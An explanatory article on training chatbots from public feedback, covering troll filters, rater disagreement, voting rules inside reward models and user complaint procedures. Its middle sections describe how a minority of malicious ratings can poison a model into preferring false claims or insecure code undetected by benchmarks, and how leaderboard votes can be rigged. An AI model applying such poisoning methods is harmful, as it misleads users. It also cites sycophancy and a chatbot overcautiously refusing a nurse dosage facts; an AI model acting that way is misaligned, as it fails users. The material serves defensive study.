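In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta looked for patterns across each user's ratings. They divided labelled messages into several parts, trained a model on all but one, and had it predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeated this until every message had a predicted label. They could then see how often each user's labels differed from the model's predictions.

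One method scores each label using both the label itself and the user's record:

$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

Here *f* is the probability the model gives to the label the user chose, *g* is the average probability it gives to the user's other labels, and *α* sets the balance between them. Suppose two people label the same ambiguous message "safe", and the model gives that label a probability of 0.5. If *α* is 0.5, and *g* is 0.9 for the first person and 0.2 for the second, their scores are 0.70 and 0.35. With a cut-off of 0.5, the company would keep only the first person's label.

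Another method removed all the labels of users who disagreed with the model too often, then removed suspicious labels from everyone else. Ju and colleagues tested it on a small task, in which a classifier learned from 200 labels to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. The "trolls" were simulated. The table shows the classifier's error rate.

| Users who supplied the labels | No filter | With filter | All false labels removed |
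|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Half gave the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Half labelled everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Half submitted only subtly unsafe messages, labelled safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

The filter undid much of the damage shown in the second row, but it also discarded many correct labels. It caught 83% of the false labels, yet only 54% of the labels it removed were false. Of 200 labels, 80 would be false, and the filter would remove about 66 of those along with 57 correct ones.

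In the last row, the filter made the results worse. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of those subtle messages, so the model had no basis for detecting the wrong labels. Filters that compare a user's feedback with what a model has learned from other users are weakest on subjects that only dishonest users have rated.

### What the retrained chatbot gained

Xu and colleagues used a similar filter on the public's ratings of BlenderBot 3, removing users who disagreed too often with a model's predictions. The filter raised a reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Paid labels helped much more than filtering. A reward model trained on about 1,900 paid labels was more accurate than one trained on roughly 79,000 unfiltered public ratings. This comparison favours the paid labels because annotators also decided which answers in the test were good.

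A smaller version of the chatbot did not improve significantly when the researchers trained it directly on the public's ratings. For the full-size version, they used a reward model trained on paid labels, public ratings and safety data to sort BlenderBot 3's past messages into good and bad. They then trained the chatbot to imitate the good messages and avoid the bad ones. As a precaution, they discarded good messages from conversations with users who had also produced unsafe messages.

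After the new chatbot had been through three rounds of training, annotators rated 94.4% of its responses as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The public liked 3.47% of its messages and disliked 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for BlenderBot 3. The annotators' test used only conversations that had been safe so far, so it doesn't measure how well the chatbot handled hostile users. Xu and colleagues didn't train a full-size version without the filters, but the small gain in the reward model's accuracy suggests that removing trolls explains little of the improvement.

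### Can one user plant a false claim?

Trolls who want to make a chatbot worse overall have to outweigh many honest users, but someone who wants to spread a single false claim may need far fewer ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 2025, since revised) tested whether an ordinary user could spread such a claim through a chatbot just by writing prompts and rating the answers.

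The researchers simulated 2,000 pieces of feedback. A tenth came from a malicious user who approved of false answers and disapproved of true ones, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. They then used mainly KTO to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on another model of about the same size.

After training, Zephyr chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. Its scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a company that relied on such tests wouldn't notice the problem.

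The effect was much weaker in answers to open questions, where people would be most likely to encounter it. At this scale, Zephyr did not repeat the claims about the animal or the markets in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 pieces of feedback were malicious, false claims appeared in only 16% of its answers. Insecure programming habits were easier to spread, and appeared in 60% of answers to open coding requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily strengthen something a model already does than teach it a new fact. The effect was much smaller with DPO, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers, although the researchers call the two methods' results comparable.

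The researchers did not test a commercial chatbot. Companies use much larger models, combine several scores and may have safeguards that outsiders can't see. The study shows a weakness in this kind of training, but not that anyone could exploit that weakness to change ChatGPT.

### Why honest users may not dilute a falsehood

Hillel and colleagues also mixed 100 malicious examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones. Zephyr still chose the false statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of malicious examples, not on their share of the data.

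Suppose someone submits 100 ratings in support of the false claim that a small town's museum has closed. The false share of the ratings on that subject is

$$\frac{m}{m+h}$$

where *m* is the number of malicious ratings and *h* is the number of honest ratings about the museum. If five honest users have rated answers about it, the false share is 95%, whether the company has ten thousand ratings in total or ten billion. If 9,900 honest users have rated such answers, it is 1%. Millions of ratings on poems and tax returns do little to change what the model says about the museum.

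Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result, though they did not test it separately. The malicious examples all push the model's parameters in the same direction, while honest feedback on other subjects mostly pushes in unrelated directions and so doesn't cancel them out.

More reassuringly, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that misleading this kind of training may take a large set of malicious preferences. That wording allows for exceptions, though, and the paper also identifies defences against deliberate attacks on a fixed set of preferences as a research gap.

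### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings each account can give. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) studied this kind of defence with the developers of Chatbot Arena, who at the time knew of no real attempts to manipulate their rankings. In a simulation, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took about 3,100 dishonest votes. Casting those votes took 206,000 prompts, because Arena picks models at random and a dishonest voter has to wait for the right one.

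With a limit of 100 prompts a day, one account would need more than five years to send that many, but 100 accounts would need only three weeks. Limits therefore depend on making accounts hard to create, through logins and checks for bots. These safeguards discourage honest people who want to stay anonymous, and a strict limit also stops a teacher who spends an afternoon carefully rating explanations of fractions. The safeguards can also be evaded. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), researchers used a computer program to vote on the live site, choosing only ties to avoid distorting the results.

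Rater reliability scores let a company reduce a user's influence without excluding them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and weights their judgements in training accordingly. The estimates may be less precise if the data doesn't identify who gave each judgement. To calculate such scores for its users, a company has to link ratings to accounts for long enough to do so, which takes away some privacy.

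Most users also rate too few answers for a reliable score. Suppose honest users disagree with the reward model on 20% of answers, and a company removes anyone who disagrees on at least 40%. If disagreements are independent, the company would remove about 12% of honest users who had rated ten answers, but fewer than one in 1,000 of those who had rated 50. An account with a single rating can't be scored, so someone could avoid the check by submitting one rating from each of many new accounts.

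A company could also wait until several unrelated users agree before training on a claim. This would stop one person from planting the story about the museum from a single account. But if the chatbot had the wrong opening hours, the curator's correction would also have to wait, perhaps forever. The rule works best on popular subjects, where honest ratings already offer some protection. The company would also need to verify that the accounts belong to different people. A stricter rule would require agreement between people who usually disagree.

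Checking a claim before training on it avoids these problems because the result doesn't depend on who rated the answer or how many people agreed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking, expert labels and retrieval (looking up sources) to keep people's preference for fluent but wrong answers out of training. This is the best defence against a planted falsehood, but experts are expensive and automated checks make mistakes. Obscure subjects may have no reliable source, or the person spreading the falsehood may also have put it online, where a check could find it. A company could leave unconfirmed claims out of training and use ratings only to decide what to check, but it would then learn more slowly from users who know something that nobody has published.

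### Honest people who look like spammers

Filters that remove unusual raters can exclude people whose experience differs from the majority's. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) cites a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists consistently disagreed with crowdworkers about what counted as hate speech. A company that judged raters by their agreement with the crowd would score the activists as unreliable, although they may have recognised insults that the crowdworkers missed.

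In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. In the first, 123 people judged whether language was harmful, and in the second, 207 crowdworkers answered a survey about their work. Spammers made up 15% of participants in the first and 19% in the second.

The filters often removed honest people who disagreed with the others. Most spammers' answers were indistinguishable from honest ones, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A person who always chooses the most common answer will agree with the majority fairly often and may pass the filter. On ChatGPT, 86% of the ratings that Chatterji and colleagues counted were thumbs-ups, so an account that gave every answer a thumbs-up could look very reliable.

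In the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming that everyone was honest. Fleisig and colleagues found that the filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of participants. When they removed more, the average answer moved further from the honest participants' average. The spammers were mostly paid workers who had failed quality checks, so people with a political or commercial motive might be easier or harder to detect.

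More sophisticated methods try to distinguish spam from consistent disagreement by a group. In simulations, the method described in *NUTMEG* (2025) recovered most of the minority's true answers, even though the minority supplied only a quarter as much data as the majority. It was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, and its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of about 4% as the share of spam rose from zero to 25%.

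A company can reduce the risk by looking at how people rate as well as what they choose. Someone who rates 50 long answers in a minute can't have read them, whatever their opinions. Staff could also read a random sample of the ratings that a filter removes. If many come from speakers of the same dialect objecting to the same word, the company should investigate the word before discarding their ratings.

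## When users disagree: what a majority of ratings does and does not show

Even if a company removed every dishonest rating, it would still have to decide what to do when honest users want different things. If it trains one reward model on everyone's feedback, the model learns a single score for each answer. Those scores settle disagreements between users by a voting rule the company may never have consciously chosen.

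Suppose many people ask a chatbot about business plans that leave out the rent, and they rank three answers: a flattering one that praises the plan and doesn't mention rent, a balanced one that praises the good parts and points out the omission, and a blunt one that only lists faults. Sixty percent of users rank the flattering answer first, the balanced one second and the blunt one last. The other 40% rank the balanced answer first, the blunt one second and the flattering one last. The flattering answer beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so it wins a majority vote.

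### The voting rule inside a reward model

A reward model may pick a different answer from the one most users prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under certain conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count. Under this voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

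| Answer | Points from each majority user | Points from each minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Balanced | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Blunt | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The balanced answer wins because nobody ranks it last. With *n* answers, the Borda count can also be written as an average:

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of people who prefer answer *a* to answer *b*. The balanced answer wins 40% of comparisons with the flattering one and 100% of those with the blunt one, for an average of 70%. The flattering answer averages 60% and the blunt one 20%.

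The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these preferences are about 0.31 for balanced, 0 for flattering and −1.24 for blunt. They imply that 58% of people would choose balanced over flattering and 82% would choose it over blunt, but the actual figures are 40% and 100%. Single scores can't match all three comparisons, but the best fit matches each answer's average. For balanced, the implied and actual figures both average 70%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that the best fit always matches these averages. Answers with higher scores therefore have higher averages, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count.

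In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say that such a reward model represents a "mythical user". In this example, this user ranks the balanced answer first, the flattering one second and the blunt one last, and no real user ranks them that way.

### When the result applies

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Changing how the company chooses the pairs can change the winner. When the company draws both answers at random from those its chatbot writes, the balanced answer wins only if more than 20% of those answers are blunt. A company whose chatbot is rarely blunt would train it towards flattery, even if users' preferences were the same. Adding several near-copies of the blunt answer would help the balanced one. Halpern and colleagues discuss this weakness at length.

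*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda result doesn't carry over to linear reward models, which score an answer by adding up weighted features. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a linear model can rank one answer above another even when every user prefers the second. Neural networks are more flexible, but they too must score unfamiliar answers from limited data.

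Companies can also change the rule by how they prepare the labels. If several annotators judge each pair and the company keeps only the majority's verdict, the reward model learns to rank answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. This is the Copeland rule, and it puts the flattering answer first because that answer beats both alternatives. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a result that training can follow pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison.

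Thumbs-ups and the hearts that Han and colleagues used each rate a single answer, so the Borda result doesn't apply to them directly. The outcome depends on how much people must like an answer before they tap. If everyone gives a thumbs-up only to their favourite, the flattering answer gets one from 60% of users and the balanced answer from 40%. But if everyone gives one to their top two, the balanced answer gets 100% and the flattering answer still gets 60%.

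In practice, a reward model may not follow any of these rules closely. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges on answers that differed in features such as flattery and length, and found that the models and judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If a little over a third of the majority falsely ranked the blunt answer above the balanced one, the balanced answer would drop below 1.2 points and the flattering one would win. These users would be hard to catch with the filters designed for trolls, because they would report their favourite truthfully.

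### When the minority gives most of the ratings

So far every user has had equal influence. Now suppose that both groups receive the same number of answers per person, but the majority rates 1% of them and the minority 3%. Of every 10,000 answers, the majority receives 6,000 and rates 60. The minority receives 4,000 and rates 120, so it supplies two thirds of the ratings.

If these ratings are comparisons, two thirds of the ratings that compare the flattering answer with the balanced one favour the balanced one. The company could truthfully report that most ratings favour the balanced answer, but not that most users do. The Borda averages change to 1.67 for the balanced answer and 0.67 for each of the other two, so the flattering answer drops to a tie with the blunt one even though no user has changed their mind.

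Differences in how often users rate can also favor a flattering answer. Under Borda count, that answer wins if the majority supplies more than two thirds of the comparisons, which happens once its members rate just over a third more often than the minority's. Companies could check for this, but OpenAI, for example, hasn't published who rates ChatGPT's answers.

### What rankings leave out

Both the majority vote and the Borda count use only the order in which people rank answers. Suppose each majority user would pay $1 to get the flattering answer instead of the balanced one, and each minority user would pay $1 for the reverse. The flattering answer is then worth an average of 20 cents more per user. But if one user in 100 believes the praise, opens the shop and loses $10,000, the loss averages $100 per user. The rankings are the same either way, and the person who loses the money may have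 ranked the flattering answer first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the people harmed do know what they need. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves its answers for most students but may leave poorer ones without information they need to afford college.

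More comparisons wouldn't necessarily solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the highest average value to users. They also prove that if people's opinions vary in the same way around every answer's average, a reward model will usually rank the answers correctly. That condition may roughly hold for minor differences in wording, but it doesn't hold for the Pell Grant, which matters little to most students and a great deal to a few.

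Gölz and colleagues calculate how much users could lose in the worst case. They define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a training method delivers. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

where *β* measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With *β* at 5, someone choosing between an answer worth 1 to them and one worth nothing picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The formula then gives 2.53, so no method can promise users more than about 39% of the best possible average. This is a worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

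Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee than this limit. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, comes close to the limit. But in the business-plan example, Nash learning would always produce the flattering answer, because that answer wins every head-to-head vote. Its better guarantee is about how much users value their answers, so it doesn't help when users value the wrong ones.

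### How much people disagree

Two large studies show that such disagreements are common. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Many conversations were about values or controversial subjects because the researchers had asked for these topics.

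The models' rankings depended on who was rating and on the topic of conversation. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, one of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since rankings based on samples of 100 people varied a lot.

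No model came close to pleasing everyone. The most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared beside three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but people still preferred another model more than half the time. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy was important, but had very mixed views on whether a chatbot should reflect their own values.

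*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips. The researchers had edited two answers to express opposing values and a third to balance them. The fourth was a default answer from Llama. Most requests concerned two contrasts that explain much of the variation in worldwide surveys of values: secular versus traditional, and self-expression versus economic and physical security.

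In every country the average person was near the middle, but many people fell on each side of both contrasts. So a company that trained one chatbot for Brazil and another for France would still face most of the disagreement. But the answers were written to bring out differences in values, and people may disagree less about a typical request for help with a spreadsheet.

The 21 language models in this study varied much less than the people did. Their English answers were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, and matched only 41% of participants' preferences. This limits what companies can learn from ratings. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want the chatbot to acknowledge their faith. If all the answers are secular, they can only choose the one they dislike least, and the company will count this as a preference for a secular answer.

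In sets of four answers generated in the usual way, a traditional one appeared 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. At least ten annotators compared the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can study disagreement instead of mistaking it for careless rating.

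### Why follow the majority?

Hundreds of millions of people use these chatbots and seem to have a better claim to shape them than a few employees do. That is one argument for following the majority, but a thumbs-up isn't much like a vote. People who tap it to say thank you don't know they are choosing how a chatbot will talk to others. Heavy users also get many votes, while people who don't use the chatbot get none.

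Majority ratings are also useful because people often know what works for them. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 10 to 100 people, with each panel choosing one model for the whole population. Small panels were more likely than large ones to choose a model that suited the population poorly. All-male panels usually made worse choices for the population than representative panels of the same size. Asking many different people is therefore a sensible way to choose defaults for matters such as length and clarity.

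Users' ratings can also act as a check on the company's own taste. The 21 models gave uniform answers, which suggests that developers left to themselves produce chatbots with similar values, even though their users' values differ widely. If users clearly preferred more traditional answers, the company would need a better reason to ignore that preference than its staff's dislike of those answers.

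### Where majorities go wrong

A majority can be mistaken about facts. If most users believe that a business plan that leaves out rent is sound, their ratings don't make it profitable. Liang and colleagues showed how training on immediate approval can reward false claims about a product. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how a general bias towards agreement in people's feedback carries over into the reward.

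A model can serve minorities worse even when it suits people better on average. In Kirk and colleagues' simulation, panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the US population slightly better on average than those chosen by representative panels, but suited non-white people worse. A company that looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panels. The simulated chatbot that harmed 2% of its users is a more extreme example, because the users it harmed also approved of it.

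Some questions shouldn't be put to a vote. A woman who asks how to leave her religion is entitled to accurate information even if most users would rather the chatbot discouraged her. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. The theorem states that no decision rule can handle every set of preferences, always respect unanimous ones, and also guarantee two or more people the final say over even one private matter each. The conflict arises because people have preferences about other people's private choices. A company could avoid much of it by ignoring those preferences, but then it would no longer be following whatever users want.

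Majority rule also tends towards uniformity, since one group's favourite becomes everyone's default. Borda count does too, because, as Halpern and colleagues note, it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics say this rewards blandness. Bridging algorithms deliberately seek such broad acceptance by looking for approval from people who usually disagree. That suits a summary of a political dispute better than a daring poem.

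### Reweighting the ratings

A company could correct for unequal participation by giving some ratings more weight. In the example, giving each majority rating three times the weight of a minority rating would return the majority to 60% of the influence and restore the original result under either voting rule.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested two versions of this idea on the PRISM data. They borrowed from citizens' assemblies, which use a lottery to choose a group that resembles the population. They trained one Llama model on ratings from all 1,394 raters, weighted by each rater's chance of selection. They trained another only on ratings from a single panel of 145 people who together matched the US population on age, education, religion and four other traits, and a third on everyone's unweighted ratings. An AI judge then ranked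 the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped write.

The weighted model beat the unweighted one in only 52.0% of comparisons, whereas the panel's model won 61.8%. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting everyone has the same training objective as an average over many such panels, so most of the extra ten points must have come from something other than the panel's representativeness, perhaps the particular people drawn or repeated training on a smaller dataset. They reduced the amount of training to check whether larger changes to the model explained the result, and the panel's model still came first, but they didn't report results for other panels. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members had been recruited in the United States.

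Reweighting also requires personal data. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) improved classifiers of offensive language with a similar method, and recommends collecting data on the traits that affect both who takes part and how they judge. A chatbot company may know users' ages and countries, but not which users like flattery. If the majority and minority in the example had the same mix of ages and countries, weights based on those traits would not change the result.

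### Separate reward models

A company could train a separate reward model for each group instead of averaging them, then use MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to improve the result for the worst-served group. In the example, this would favour the balanced answer, since the flattering and blunt answers each come last for one group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists this approach among several proposed alternatives to a single pooled reward. But the company has to know who belongs to which group. Gölz and colleagues point out that it can't work this out from ratings if users are unlabelled and may have made only one comparison each.

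Giving each group its own model could also drive the groups apart. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback based on opinion surveys. The simulated users were 90% Democrats for one model and 90% Republicans for the other. The researchers then tested both models on 160 new questions that divide the two parties. The two models in a pair answered 12% to 41% of the questions differently, depending on the type of model, and on average the differences followed party lines in every run.

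In a smaller experiment that ran each condition once, mixing the feedback reduced the share of differing answers from 31.9% to 3.8%. The 90–10 split was deliberately extreme, and some of the differences may be due to chance variation in training. But the worry applies to models from competing companies as well as to separate models within one company. In an earlier experiment that Törnberg and colleagues cite, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude.

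A company can instead keep one reward model and have it estimate how much people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues built one that predicts a range of scores for each answer. The flattering answer would have a wide range and the balanced one a narrow range, so a cautious company could score each answer near the bottom of its range and choose the balanced one. They tested this on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to get around safety rules. Using the bottom of the range reduced this to 13.4%, but was slightly less accurate for judging helpfulness. If a company used this method everywhere, it would penalise any answer that divides opinion, including a true one.

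### Personal answers

Personalisation could give all users their first choice by flattering those who want flattery and giving everyone else the balanced answer. This requires information about what each user wants. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a method that reproduces groups' preferences in proportion to their size, which here would mean flattering 60% of the time. If the chatbot flattered at random at that rate, only 52% of users would get their first choice, compared with 60% if it always flattered.

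Learning a whole reward model for each person would take far more ratings than most people give. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a cheaper approach that gives each person a weighted mix of a few shared scores:

$$R_n = w_{n,1}v_1 + w_{n,2}v_2 + \dots + w_{n,K}v_K$$

For business plans, *v*₁ might score encouragement and *v*₂ candour. The company would then need to learn only two weights, *w*, for user *n*. This takes fewer ratings, but it still leaves out people who never rate anything.

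Törnberg and colleagues also tested whether a single model could adapt to its users. They trained it on a balanced mix of feedback that stated each user's party, then asked it the same questions with the user identified as a Democrat and as a Republican. The Mistral model's answers differed on about 19% to 24% of questions, but a small Qwen model's differed on only 3% to 4%. They ran this test only once per model, so the gap between the models is tentative. Where the method works, two people may get different answers to the same political question without knowing it.

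Personalisation is most useful where nobody is harmed by getting what they ask for, as with tone, length or references to faith. It is a poor solution for the business plans, because everyone who prefers flattery would receive it, including people about to lose their savings. Personalisation also gives a chatbot the information it needs to treat a vulnerable 2% of users differently.

### Rules that ratings can't override

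A company can also set limits that no number of thumbs-ups will change. OpenAI moved toward this when it graded GPT-5 for sycophancy. A rule for business plans might require the chatbot to mention any major cost that the user has left out.

Somebody still has to write the rules. The 75 principles that Sana and colleagues used came from 1,127 suggestions and 38,252 votes, so the organisers had to decide whom to invite and how to count the votes. Halpern and colleagues observe that such a set of principles is a product of combining people's preferences, and that someone must use judgement when the principles conflict. If only employees write the rules, the company's taste again shapes the model, this time through what they write. Törnberg and colleagues similarly argue that pooling feedback still requires deciding whose preferences define the shared target.

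Rules and ratings work better together than alone. The rule about missing costs would exclude the flattering answer but leave both the balanced and the blunt ones. The company could then easily use ratings to choose between them, because every user in the example prefers balanced to blunt. The result would no longer depend on how often each group rates, or on whether the company uses a majority vote or a Borda count.

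The rule would still deny 60% of users the answer they ranked first. To justify that, the company would need evidence that leaving out the rent harms people, not just its own dislike of flattery. Records of what users did after reading each kind of answer could provide that evidence.

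## Ways for users to dispute a model's answers or rules

If a company sets rules that ratings can't override, it needs another way to learn when a rule is wrong. Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a painkiller because its rule against discussing overdoses is too broad. She can tap the thumbs-down, but that records only that she disliked the answer. A procedure for disputing the rule might serve her better, depending partly on who may object, whether they must give a reason, who decides, whether they get a reply, and whether the model can change.

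Existing procedures tend to do well on some of these questions and badly on others. The nurse can argue with the chatbot and get a reply in seconds, but other nurses will still meet the same refusal. If the company surveys the public about its rules, it may change them for everyone, but she may not be invited to take part.

### Arguing with a companion

In *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024), Fan, Pei and colleagues studied people who tried to correct biased remarks by companion chatbots, such as the characters on Replika and Character.AI. They collected 77 complaints from seven social media platforms, then interviewed 20 experienced users who had complained publicly and tried to change a chatbot's behaviour. Misogyny came up in 48 of the complaints and bias against LGBTQ+ people in 30. One user who had introduced themselves as disabled reported that a character threw their crutches out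 of the window during an argument.

The 20 participants used seven strategies. Eleven erased part of the conversation, asked for a new answer or rewrote the chatbot's answer themselves. Eleven reasoned with the chatbot, often in the role of a parent or teacher, and nine gave it low ratings. Eight edited the character's description, for example by turning a "playboy" into a gentleman. Some coaxed the chatbot gently, got angry, or used "OOC" (out of character), a role-players' convention for stepping outside the story to discuss it.

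Erasing a remark often didn't stop the companion from making another like it. Patient teaching seemed to last longer, but one participant found that a character they had made gentler still made discriminatory remarks to a new account. This is expected, since chatting with a model doesn't change its parameters. All 20 participants thought of companions partly as babies that users raise well or badly, and several worried that abusive users were corrupting them. Abusive conversations can affect later users only if the company trains on them or otherwise carries them over.

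Another participant was pleased that the chatbot argued at first but gradually came to agree completely. This is weak evidence that it had learned anything, since a sycophantic model also comes to agree with users who are wrong. Two participants were psychologically hurt by arguing with a chatbot for hours without changing its behaviour.

Fan and colleagues chose people who had persisted and asked them how well each strategy seemed to work, so the study can't show how often corrections succeed. They object that RLHF reduces users to suppliers of training data, and *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) similarly criticises the dominant methods for treating users as passive. But Fan's participants were already very active. Their only way to make a correction apply to anyone else was to give low ratings, which one participant thought would matter only in large numbers.

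### WeAudit: comparing, discussing and reporting

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed WeAudit, a website where users work together to find harmful AI behaviour and report it in a form developers can use. They tested it with Stable Diffusion, which generates images, and expect people to need more help examining text.

A user starts by comparing the results of two prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The user then fills in a form that asks what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. The form asks these questions because all 11 people in an earlier trial had struggled to explain what was wrong. Describing a better result often makes the complaint clearer, even if developers don't adopt the suggestion.

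For the main study, 45 students at an American university each used the site for 40 minutes. They filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts. Over the next three weeks, 17 of them posted 62 comments on the site's forum. The researchers also paid 84 people to judge whether they could understand why the reporter found the result harmful. This is a better test than whether they agreed, because a complaint from a small group can pass it. On average, about 80% said they could understand.

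Ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living, mostly at large American technology companies, then reviewed the reports. All found them useful for understanding and reducing harm. Several valued the explanations because their companies otherwise collected little more than preferences. They also worried about how to analyse so many written answers.

In a few cases, most checkers did not understand a reported harm that every member of the research team understood. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from members of marginalised groups that few checkers belonged to. The forum can help, since one good explanation there may persuade a developer to look again at such a report.

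The reports also covered affected groups unevenly, with race and gender making up 69% of the tags for those groups. Students who had read more of the site's sample reports filed more reports per prompt they tried (correlation 0.77), but some of them submitted close variations on the samples. That may explain part of the correlation, because adapting a known problem takes fewer attempts than finding a new one. Deng and colleagues had no comparison group using an ordinary complaint form, so the study doesn't show how much each feature helped.

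A bigger limitation is that the students had no power over Stable Diffusion. Nobody changed it in response to their reports, and the reviewers were only imagining how they would use such a site at work. Several said they would prioritise reports that surprised other users, and one explained that these problems might attract media attention. Deng and colleagues point out that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people harmed. They also acknowledge that WeAudit lets developers decide whether to act, and suggest that users need ways to organise independently.

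*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a later design in which AI agents suggest prompts, point out possible failures, draft the report and combine findings for developers. This could make thousands of reports manageable. However, if an agent both finds and explains the fault, the report may reflect what the agent classifies as harm more than the user's experience, which the report was meant to capture.

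### Community Notes: agreement between opponents

On X, formerly Twitter, other users decide whether an objection deserves attention. Contributors to its Community Notes programme write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Any user who has been active enough can become a contributor, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). Meta has modelled its own programme on X's.

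*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the core formula, which predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is compared with others. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the software works out from past ratings without asking anyone about their politics. If both numbers have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after the formula accounts for viewpoint and generosity. X publishes the note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful at −0.08 or below. A note that scores between those thresholds needs more ratings.

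Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of 1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Assume that *μ* is 0.2 and that all the raters are equally generous, so *i*ᵤ is 0.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the 90 | 90 | 72 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the ten | 0 | 8 |
| Share of all raters | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness, *i*ₙ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
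| Published? | No | Yes |

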